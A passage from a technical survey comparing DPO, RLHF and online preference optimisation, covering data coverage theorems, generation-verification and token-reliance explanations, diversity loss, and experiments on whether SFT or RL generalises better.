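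Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A learner can recognise a successful route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it needs to know the right direction at every junction it might reach. Policies and rewards correspond one to one in theory, but converting a reward into a policy means solving a reinforcement learning problem, which is much harder than reading a policy's value function from the logarithms of its token probabilities.

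#### Sparse rewards

If the reward depends on only a few features, a reward model can use that to learn from less data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which DPO loses this advantage. Each response has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with the reward

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,\theta_{\text{sparse}}^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b),\qquad \psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+\theta_{\text{dense}}^\top\psi(a).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{sparse}}$ has $d$ entries, only $k$ of them non-zero, while $\theta_{\text{dense}}$ can have $d$ non-zero entries. The weight on the second token's feature $\psi_1$ is fixed in advance.

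A reward model takes both tokens as input and can use $\psi_1(a,b)$ directly, so it only has to learn $\theta_{\text{sparse}}$. A policy chooses $a$ before $b$, so it has to account for the average of $\exp(\psi_1(a,b))$ over possible second tokens. The logarithm of that average is $\theta_{\text{dense}}^\top\psi(a)$ plus a constant, so the policy's weights for the first token are $\theta_{\text{sparse}}+\theta_{\text{dense}}$, which aren't sparse.

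The table gives the mean squared error in reward differences on the compared pairs, leaving out constants. The numbers are for $d=4096$, $k=205$ (5% of the features) and 140 million comparisons.

| Method | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best set of $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.000012 |
| Reward model, $\ell_1$ penalty | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.0035 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.000029 |

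Finding the error for the best set of features requires searching every set of 205 features out of 4,096, which no computer could do. The $\ell_1$ method is practical. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives most of the weights to zero.

The example uses 140 million comparisons because the lower bound on DPO's error requires $n$ to be of order $d^2\log d$. At that size, the guarantee for the practical method is more than 100 times worse than DPO's. The $\ell_1$ guarantee is better than $d/n$ only below about 9,800 comparisons, where Shi and colleagues haven't proved that DPO must do badly. So the theorem doesn't prove that any reward-learning method developers could run beats DPO. The $\ell_1$ guarantee may be loose, since methods of this kind often achieve the faster rate on well-conditioned data, which the theorem assumes.

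The theoretical advantage is also modest at realistic levels of sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite measurements by Yao and others in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With $d=4096$, the ratio of $d$ to $k\log d$ is then between 1.6 and 2.9. The bounds prove a gap in the quality of the final policy only if $k$ is below about 59, or 1.4% of the features.

Another difficulty with the lower bound is that it treats the dense weights as unknown, but anyone who knows the features and the reference policy can calculate them. A DPO learner that subtracted them would face a sparse problem again. Ordinary DPO doesn't do this, so the example illustrates a real but avoidable weakness.

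The features and the dataset are artificial too (the second token of every training response repeats the first), and the theorems don't extend to three or more tokens. Shi and colleagues argue that the general point still holds, because the policy always has to learn the value function. In their GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. Neither used a method designed for sparsity, so this result supports the general point more than it supports the theorem.

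### Is it easier to judge a summary than to write one?

Swamy and colleagues call the difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap, and think it explains why two-stage methods usually beat DPO in practice. They tested the idea by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts.

The experiment was designed so that the two methods differed only in the use of a reward model. Both started from the same SFT model, used the same human comparisons, trained with DPO and took the same number of training steps. The reward model was the same network with one extra linear layer. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. This is online DPO with labels from a reward model, so it needed no new human judgements.

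Online DPO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO when GPT-4o judged the outputs, by 10 to 12 percentage points in a test with varying amounts of data. The two should have performed equally well if the equivalence theorem described real training. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished ordinary DPO on the same comparisons. Online DPO did better on the training objective too, so the result doesn't just reflect how GPT-4o judges outputs.

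The paper considers five other explanations before turning to its own.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples are more informative | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| DPO doesn't stay close enough to the reference | Both versions used the same penalty, and in earlier work an added KL term didn't close the gap |
| More samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely changed the win rate |
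| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved a DPO policy when all the training responses came from the SFT model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones |

Two of these arguments are weaker than the rest of the evidence. The information argument against the first explanation applies to an ideal learner, and the experiment shows that real learners aren't ideal. Using the same penalty doesn't rule out the second explanation either, because DPO applies the penalty only to responses in its data, which may be very different from those the policy generates. Swamy and colleagues accept that such factors may contribute.

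In the experiment on varied data, online DPO starting from the SFT model did only about as well as ordinary DPO when all the training responses came from that model. Online DPO's advantage in the main experiment may therefore depend partly on the human comparisons, which included responses from many different policies.

The last explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better. It was tested by comparing three types of reward model built from the same network: an ordinary one, one that sums the log-probabilities of the tokens, and DPO's implicit reward, which also includes the reference policy. The ordinary model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the implicit reward the least. The same order appeared when each model was used to pick the best of many new summaries. These results support the explanation but don't show why explicit reward models generalise better.

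#### The generation-verification hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues propose that people judge summaries by fairly simple rules, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. If so, the reward model learns a simple reward, and reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reinforcement learning stage loses nothing, RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the smaller set of policies.

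This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, because the theorem concerns the best-fitting function in a class and the hypothesis concerns which function a network tends to find with limited data. A developer could in theory restrict DPO to the same set of policies, but the only known way to describe that set is to train a reward model first.

If the hypothesis is right, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. In the experiments, much smaller reward models picked summaries almost as well as models the size of the policy, and much larger ones did no better. This is consistent with the reward being simple, but it could also happen if the comparisons were too few or too noisy for a larger model to learn anything more.

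It also predicts that the advantage of online DPO should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two:

- **Two-word summaries.** A policy that writes so little hardly needs to plan ahead. Online DPO improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.
- **Word overlap.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A judge needs to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, while more training with ordinary DPO helped slightly.

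Both results support the hypothesis, which predicted them. But the policy also can't drift much when summaries are only two words long, so explanations based on drift predict the same result. When the reward was word overlap, the reward model probably couldn't learn it well, and every explanation predicts that a bad reward model wouldn't help.

With unlimited data, DPO should catch up, because the comparisons would eventually determine the right policy everywhere. But the gap stayed about the same as the dataset grew to its full size. Swamy and colleagues conclude that summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had. That is plausible, but it means this experiment couldn't have produced evidence against their explanation.

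### Does DPO learn words instead of meanings?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also finds that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones built from the same language model and trained on the same data, but it attributes the gap instead to how they calculate the score. An explicit model applies a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the response. An implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens, and the paper finds, in both theory and experiments, that it relies more on superficial cues in those tokens.

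For example, suppose the comparisons favour emails that say "I'm sorry". DPO raises the probability of those words directly. An email that says "My apologies" uses different tokens, so its implicit reward may hardly change. An explicit reward model is likely to represent the two phrases similarly and score both highly. The paper finds that implicit rewards often do worse than explicit ones, both when the wording shifts in this way and on responses like those in training.

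The paper disputes the claim that implicit rewards struggle because they have to generate responses as well as judge them. This challenges the generation-verification hypothesis, at least as an explanation for why implicit rewards are less accurate. It doesn't affect the narrower claim that a policy can be a more complicated function than a reward.

The two tests by Swamy and colleagues probably can't distinguish between the explanations, because both explanations predict a small gap on both tasks. ROUGE-L rewards particular words, so relying on words is the right strategy there, and a two-word summary has little meaning beyond its words. A better test would keep judging a response as hard as writing one, but change the wording between training and testing. The generation-verification hypothesis then predicts no advantage for an explicit reward model, while the token explanation predicts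 a clear one.

Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of two-stage methods to grow in long conversations and in tasks where a model acts over many steps, because planning becomes harder while success often stays easy to recognise. If the main problem is instead reliance on particular words, the advantage should depend more on how much the wording varies than on how long the task is.

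## What must the preference data cover for DPO and for RLHF?

An implicit reward's generalisation matters most for responses that nobody compared. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs data covering every response a policy could give. RLHF needs data covering only policies near the reference policy, because it computes the KL penalty on samples from the policy being trained.

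### Three responses, two of them compared

Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million. People compare only A with B, three of four annotators prefer A, and $\beta=0.5$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, and it is lowest when that ratio is 9. Two very different policies fit the data equally well:

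| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.009, 0.001, 0.99 |
| DPO loss | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0.37 | 13.6 |
| KL penalty at $\beta=0.5$ | 0.18 | 6.8 |

For the second policy, the log ratios in the DPO loss are −4.0 for A and −6.2 for B, and neither shows that the missing probability went to C. A learner that samples from the second policy draws C 99% of the time, with a log ratio of 13.8, so it can easily distinguish the policies using a KL term computed on those samples.

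The example shows that the loss permits the second policy, but it doesn't show that training would produce it. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on the DPO loss would never change C's score. In a neural network, all responses share weights, so training that favours A over B can also raise C's score.

### The two theorems

Let $\epsilon$ again be the RMS error in predicted reward differences between pairs of responses from the reference policy. For DPO the prediction comes from the implicit reward. Global coverage means that no policy at all is more than $C_{\text{glob}}$ times as likely as the reference policy to give any response. Since some policy always gives the rarest response, $C_{\text{glob}}$ is 1 divided by that response's probability. Local coverage makes the same demand only of policies within $K$ nats of the reference, with a constant $C_K$. If all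 true and learned rewards lie in a range of width $R$, then

$$G_\beta(\hat\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le C_{\text{glob}}\,\epsilon,\qquad G_\beta(\hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le C_K\,\epsilon\quad\text{with }K=R/\beta.$$

The DPO bound doesn't need the limit on learned rewards. The proofs share their first two steps:

1. Each policy is optimal for its own learned reward, so the three-bracket argument from the section on policy drift limits its regularised gap to the average error in the predicted reward difference between a response from the best policy and one from the learned policy.
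2. Each of those two responses is at most $C$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so the mean squared error on such pairs is at most $C^2\epsilon^2$.
3. For RLHF, the closed form shows that the KL divergence is at most the policy's gain in average learned reward divided by $\beta$. That gain can't exceed $R$, so the policy stays within $R/\beta$ nats of the reference.

DPO has no third step because nothing limits its implicit reward on responses outside the data. Song and colleagues show that its regularised gap can be infinite if the reference policy never produces C. A small error is enough in their counterexample. If the implicit reward is 0.05 too low on both A and B, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-0.05/\beta}$ and the lost probability can go to C. The loss is 9.5% at $\beta=0.5$ and 63% at $\beta=0.05$. A real language model gives every text some probability, so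 in practice the gap would be large instead of infinite.

The RLHF theorem is weaker than it looks because $C_K$ can also be enormous, as the paper points out. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is 20 nats. The earlier policy that gives one 100-token response 1% of the time is only 0.64 nats from the reference, yet it makes that response about $10^{28}$ times as likely as the reference does.

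The closed form gives a better constant. As an earlier section showed, an RLHF policy can't raise any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, so this factor can replace $C_K$. Bounding the errors of the two policies separately also improves $C$ to $\sqrt{2C}$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is then 0.19 at $\beta=0.5$ but over 1,500 at $\beta=0.05$. So RLHF has a clearly better guarantee under a strong penalty, but neither method has a useful one under a weak penalty. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage isn't enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. The four-response example that Huang and colleagues use to motivate chi-squared preference optimisation supports this.

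The previous section's theorem that RLHF and DPO give the same policy whatever the coverage applies only when the classes match, and here they differ. The second policy's implicit reward for C is 8.9 higher than for A, which a reward model with a range of 2 could never produce. If the reward model could, RLHF might choose the second policy as well. Developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, so a limited range is realistic for RLHF. Imposing the same limit on DPO would mean checking the implicit reward on responses outside the data, which sampling from the policy makes possible.

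### When missing responses are not a problem

If rewards are linear in shared features, a model can learn about responses outside the data from comparisons, as earlier sections showed. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, where B's features lie halfway between those of A and C. Suppose their rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10 respectively. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make A the best response.) Comparing A with B shows that reward increases towards C, and DPO with $\beta=1$ raises the probability of C from a third to about 99%.

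The probabilities of A and B both fall, although B won most of its comparisons. Several teams have observed DPO lowering the probability of preferred responses, and this example shows that the drop isn't always a fault. In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both DPO and online reinforcement learning lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which never appeared in the data.

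In another simulation, 500 responses shared no features and half were missing from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the missing half, whatever their quality. Plain gradient descent starting from a uniform policy can't raise that average when each response has its own score, so the result probably depends on the optimiser or on how the simulation represented the policy.

### Adding on-policy KL to DPO

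The three-response example suggests a simple repair, which Song and colleagues call hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and estimates the second term from responses that the current policy writes during training. Nobody has to label these responses, and there is no reward model. If the KL term keeps the policy within $R/\beta$ nats of the reference, HyPO has the same form of guarantee as RLHF.

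The main test trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the results:

| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL (nats) | HyPO KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is large, and HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data. This is good evidence that DPO fails to control drift on its own samples.

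The chat results are harder to interpret. HyPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, HyPO scored 8.09 and DPO 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before training with either method. The HyPO run also included a length penalty that the DPO run didn't have, and it took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

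HyPO did worse at summarisation than PPO with a reward model, even though both control KL on the policy's own samples. Song and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may generalise better, which would be an advantage separate from coverage.

### How much of the gap does coverage explain?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested coverage more directly. They used IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, for both online and offline training. The offline version learned from a fixed dataset. The online version sampled pairs from its current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset labelled them. The study used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges.

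On four datasets, online training generally achieved a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was always higher. Both methods eventually over-optimised. The researchers then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run. The policy trained on the shuffled pairs saw the same responses and labels, but it lost most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets.

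This rules out the explanation that online training does better only because its data are more varied. It is weaker evidence against the theory of Song and colleagues, because the saved pairs cover only the responses that one online run produced. A policy that learns from those pairs in another order can start to produce other responses, and no new samples will correct it. DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover those responses too.

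Coverage explained more in some settings. Shuffled data came close to matching online training on the Chat Arena dataset, and more generally when the loss was plain SFT on the winner of each pair. On two of three tasks, the shuffled runs also narrowed the gap to online training considerably as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, while the gap for the original offline data shrank more slowly.

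A dataset of good responses can still have poor coverage. Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the final online policy, a very good one, wrote both responses in every pair. Offline training on it barely improved the SFT model. In the three-response example, this is like comparing A with B when the starting policy nearly always gives C. The policy then learns which good response is better, but not to stop giving C, the bad one. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model.

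Swamy and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that regularisation fully explains why online methods outperform offline ones. SimPO, an offline method with no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also still do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy isn't useful. These results don't show that coverage is unimportant, but they allow for other explanations, such as the generation-verification hypothesis.

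#### How fresh do the samples need to be?

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO updates the model that writes its training responses. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and used an automatic checker to label answers to mathematics problems. On the Math500 test set, accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
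|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% |
| DPO, new samples from an updated model every 100 steps | 58.9% |
| DPO, updated every step | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 58.1% |

The last three are within the margin of error of one another, so samples don't have to come from exactly the current policy. This fits the finding by Tang and colleagues that a little shuffling does no harm. Poor coverage of later policies could explain the 5-point deficit, but poor coverage of the reference policy can't, because the offline responses came from the starting model itself.

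Online and semi-online DPO also clearly beat offline DPO on open-ended instructions, where a fixed reward model labelled the responses. Responses grew longer because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher, though the benchmarks are designed to correct for this.

In the mathematics runs, adding an SFT loss on winning responses didn't help online DPO, and the probability of those responses barely fell. This smaller result fits the three-response account well. If probability shifts to C during online training, the policy soon samples C and the checker labels it, which leaves little for an extra loss to correct.

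### New labels and old ones

A checker's verdict on a new answer is new information about the true reward. A fixed reward model's score is not, by the data-processing argument in the previous section. The methods differ in what they can discover about C:

| Method | What happens with C | New human information |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | The loss leaves its probability open | None |
| HyPO | The KL term discourages it | None |
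| RLHF, or online DPO with a fixed reward model | The reward model guesses its quality | None |
| Online DPO with human labels | People judge it if the policy happens to give it | About responses the policy already gives |
| Online DPO with an exploration bonus and human labels | The policy tries it deliberately, and people judge it | About unfamiliar responses too |

Relabelling can still improve a policy, as Swamy and colleagues found, but if the reward model is wrong about C, labelling more samples of C will only repeat the mistake. Human labels cost more than the reward model's. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that needs no judge in the training loop. The developer generates one batch of responses from the model before training and can mix it with existing comparisons.

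#### Why sampling alone may not be enough

Even unlimited human labels don't help with a response that the policy never gives. Suppose a response with reward 1 has probability $e^{-10}$ under the reference policy, about 1 in 22,000, and the only alternative has reward 0. At $\beta=0.05$ the regularised optimum gives the good response over 99.99% of the time. Online DPO starts from the reference policy and draws two responses per round, so it needs about 11,000 rounds on average to draw the good one. Until then it learns nothing, and its regularised gap stays at 0.5.

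*Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves this. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, online DPO keeps a gap of at least 1/8 for $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$.

The proposed remedy, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and minimises

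$$\sum_i\ell_i^{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$, $\tilde y_i$ is its reference response and $\alpha>0$. The second term is an exploration bonus. It lowers the probability of familiar responses, which pushes the policy towards others that might be better. This is the reverse of the SFT loss that Liu and colleagues add to offline DPO. With a fixed dataset it is safer to pull probability back from C, but if people can judge new responses, trying C is worthwhile because they will expose it if it is bad. The online algorithm in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) relies on the same change of sign.

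XPO's guarantee replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability, the coverage that the best possible data distribution would provide. With two responses it is at most 2, however small $\beta$ is. With $R$ as the reward range and $V$ as a limit on the implicit rewards of the candidate policies, the regularised gap after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\,\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}.$$

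With $V=R=1$, $C_{\text{cov}}=2$, a million candidate policies, 40,000 comparisons, $\delta=0.05$ and the constant set to 1, this bound is 5.8, so it is useless as a numerical guarantee. The theorem matters because it removes $e^{1/\beta}$ from the bound. But coverability can be large. It equals the number of possible responses if the class contains every possible policy, so the theorem helps only when the candidate policies have a lot in common. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

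#### Collecting labels in batches

Developers usually buy labels in batches. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites projects that collected new comparisons roughly weekly. One of these, Llama 2, started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in its training data throughout.

Their algorithm uses two policies in each round. The main policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the current reward model. The second, called the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair, and its reward doesn't matter. If the existing data already cover the best policy well relative to the reference, the enhancer can be the reference policy. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses an enhancer, within a KL limit, whose responses have the most uncertain reward relative to the main policy's.

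With linear rewards, this uncertainty can be high for only a limited number of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues use a lemma that bounds this number when comparisons arrive one at a time. On a scale where 1 means no relevant data, at most about 94,000 comparisons can have an uncertainty above 0.5 when $d=4096$. This limit doesn't depend on the reference policy's coverage. Finding the most uncertain response is much harder for a neural network, which has no fixed features.

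*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a more favourable result for learning without exploration. With large enough batches, each update of online DPO improves the coverage for the next one, but the required batch size depends on coverage. In the example where the good response has a 1-in-22,000 chance of being sampled, a batch of 1,000 pairs has only a 9% chance of containing it.

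## Do models trained with RLHF or RL in fact generalise better than fine-tuned ones?

The theorems guarantee very little about new kinds of prompt, but experiments can test whether RLHF handles them better than SFT. Most of the well-known experiments use verifiable rewards, though, so they don't test how reward-model error affects generalisation.

### Experiments with a learned reward

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the methods using reward models trained on human judgements. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 written summaries for SFT and about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. PPO started from the SFT model with $\beta=0.05$. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, which uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. To test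 transfer, they had the models summarise news articles, and GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference.

Best-of-16 did better than RLHF, and RLHF did better than SFT, on both Reddit posts and news. But all three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's lead on the new task was mostly the lead it already had on Reddit. The reward model transferred well, predicting 75.8% of human choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% of those between news summaries, where human labellers also agree with each other less often.

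For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing SFT and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm. On instructions from a mix of other datasets, the two methods again lost about the same amount of performance, although RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 percentage points. On instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance, RLHF kept much more of its performance than SFT. This is fairly good evidence that RLHF generalises better when instructions differ greatly from the training data.

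Part of RLHF's advantage may come from extra data, because the RLHF models benefited from tens of thousands of human comparisons that the SFT models never used. GPT-4's judgements are also open to doubt. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred each of them 30% of the time. That sample is far too small to overturn the main result, but it gives no sign that people found the RLHF news summaries better than the SFT ones.

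Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters on part of the Reddit data, such as the shorter posts, and tested them on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-$N$ again did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. Another reward model, trained on the full set of comparisons, scored the outputs. It may share errors with the reward models used in training, which would favour best-of-$N$ and RLHF because both rely on a reward model.

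### The loss of diversity

RLHF made the summaries much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each post and measured how many different word sequences they contained and how much their meanings differed. They also measured variety across posts, using one summary of each. The table gives the scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT models, where higher means more varied.

| Measure | SFT, same post | RLHF, same post | SFT, different posts | RLHF, different posts |
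|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries still varied from post to post. With LLaMA, RLHF also slightly reduced variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, though their measures suit short texts better than long answers.

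Errors in the reward model alone can cause some of this loss of variety. Suppose a prompt has many responses that are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and the learned scores contain normally distributed errors with standard deviation $s$. The KL-regularised optimum then has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats from the reference. With $s=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, this is 2 nats, which cuts the effective number of responses (the exponential of the entropy) by a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$. With $\beta=0.5$, it is only 0.02 nats, and almost all the variety remains.

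Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties of $\beta=0.01$, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, and found that higher penalties made the summaries of each post less varied and generally worse. A stronger penalty should preserve diversity, because the closed-form policy approaches the SFT model as $\beta$ grows. The result therefore suggests that PPO didn't get close to the optimum that much of the theory assumes.

The SFT stage matters as well as the reward stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the diversity of a model's next-token predictions and the diversity of its finished outputs. The problem also extends beyond learned rewards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies it in training with verifiable rewards.

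### Experiments with a checkable reward

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In one, it had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. In the other, it had to follow directions through real city streets. Each task had a text version and an image version.

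All the models began with some SFT. One copy then continued with SFT and another switched to PPO, with equal compute. In the card task, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For navigation, training used compass directions and the test used "left" and "right". The visual tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the route from New York to other cities.

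| Test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The pattern is very consistent, but RL's gains under the new card rule are small and depend on letting the model try again after a checker comments on its answer. In the text version of the card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

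RL also needed a suitable starting point. Without any SFT, every RL run failed because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to score. RL failed after too much SFT as well, because the model kept applying the old rule.

None of the theorems in earlier sections predicts the difference between the methods. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model that reads the rule and a model that has memorised it make the same predictions in training, so they have the same log-loss and earn the same reward. The SFT bound applies only to prompts like the training prompts, so SFT's collapse under a new rule doesn't contradict the bound. But the reward contained no information about other rules either, so RL's advantage must come from how each kind of training changes the network.

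### Varying the prompts and adding reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor generalisation comes from SFT itself or from its data. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

Lin and colleagues first reproduced the failure. When the prompt renamed the moves, for example so that 1 meant "up", models trained on answers alone scored zero. They then kept the renamed moves in the prompt but scored the answers by the old names. The Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles under this scoring, so it could still play Sokoban well but was using the old names despite the instructions.

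They made two changes to the demonstrations. The first replaced the names of the moves with random words in every example, or varied the values of the face cards. The second added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows the Qwen results, with the three renamed versions of Sokoban averaged.

| Training | Sokoban as trained | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, 11–12–13 rule |
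|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 67% | 10% | 80% |

With both changes, SFT did better than RL on all of these tests. Across both models and all the variants, RL kept a lead only in the five-card version of the game with Llama. Varied prompts resolved the failures on the renamed moves, but they raised accuracy by just one point on the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested, although Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues found. On the card rule, the improvement came from the reasoning, perhaps because the new rule requires arithmetic with numbers that never came up in training.

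Three other details of the experiments weaken the table's evidence for SFT. The written reasoning came from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained with RL on the same tasks, so SFT was partly copying what RL had found. Lin and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test variants, which a developer facing unknown prompts can't do. Kirk and colleagues chose theirs using data like the training data. The RL runs on Sokoban may also have been poor, since the Llama model scored only 43% even on the puzzles it trained on.

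### Training for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some studies stopped SFT too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its other abilities had improved little or got worse. After eight passes, its accuracy had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

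When training was short, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With 640 training steps of the same size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. This seems to conflict with a bound that improves with $n$, but the SFT bound assumes that training finds the best-fitting policy, and one pass over long, difficult examples probably doesn't get close to it.

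The content of the training data also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems lowered the science score to 38.4%, below the model's starting score. Training on worked reasoning from a simple arithmetic game raised it to 53.0%, even though the game contains no science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach fails. The smallest model they tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing from the mathematics data and mostly wrote longer answers.

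They also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. SFT also had the advantage of using a larger model's solutions, while the model trained with GRPO had to generate its own.

### Matching the amount and source of data

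Hou and colleagues noticed that RL usually uses much more training data than SFT. For each mathematics problem, their GRPO run sampled eight solutions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while SFT normally uses one. They trained models with both methods on about 17,000 problems and tested them on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. For SFT, they varied the number of solutions per problem and whether these came from a stronger 14-billion-parameter model or from the RL-trained model.

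| Training | Average on 12 benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, one solution each, stronger model | 34.9 | 41.7 |
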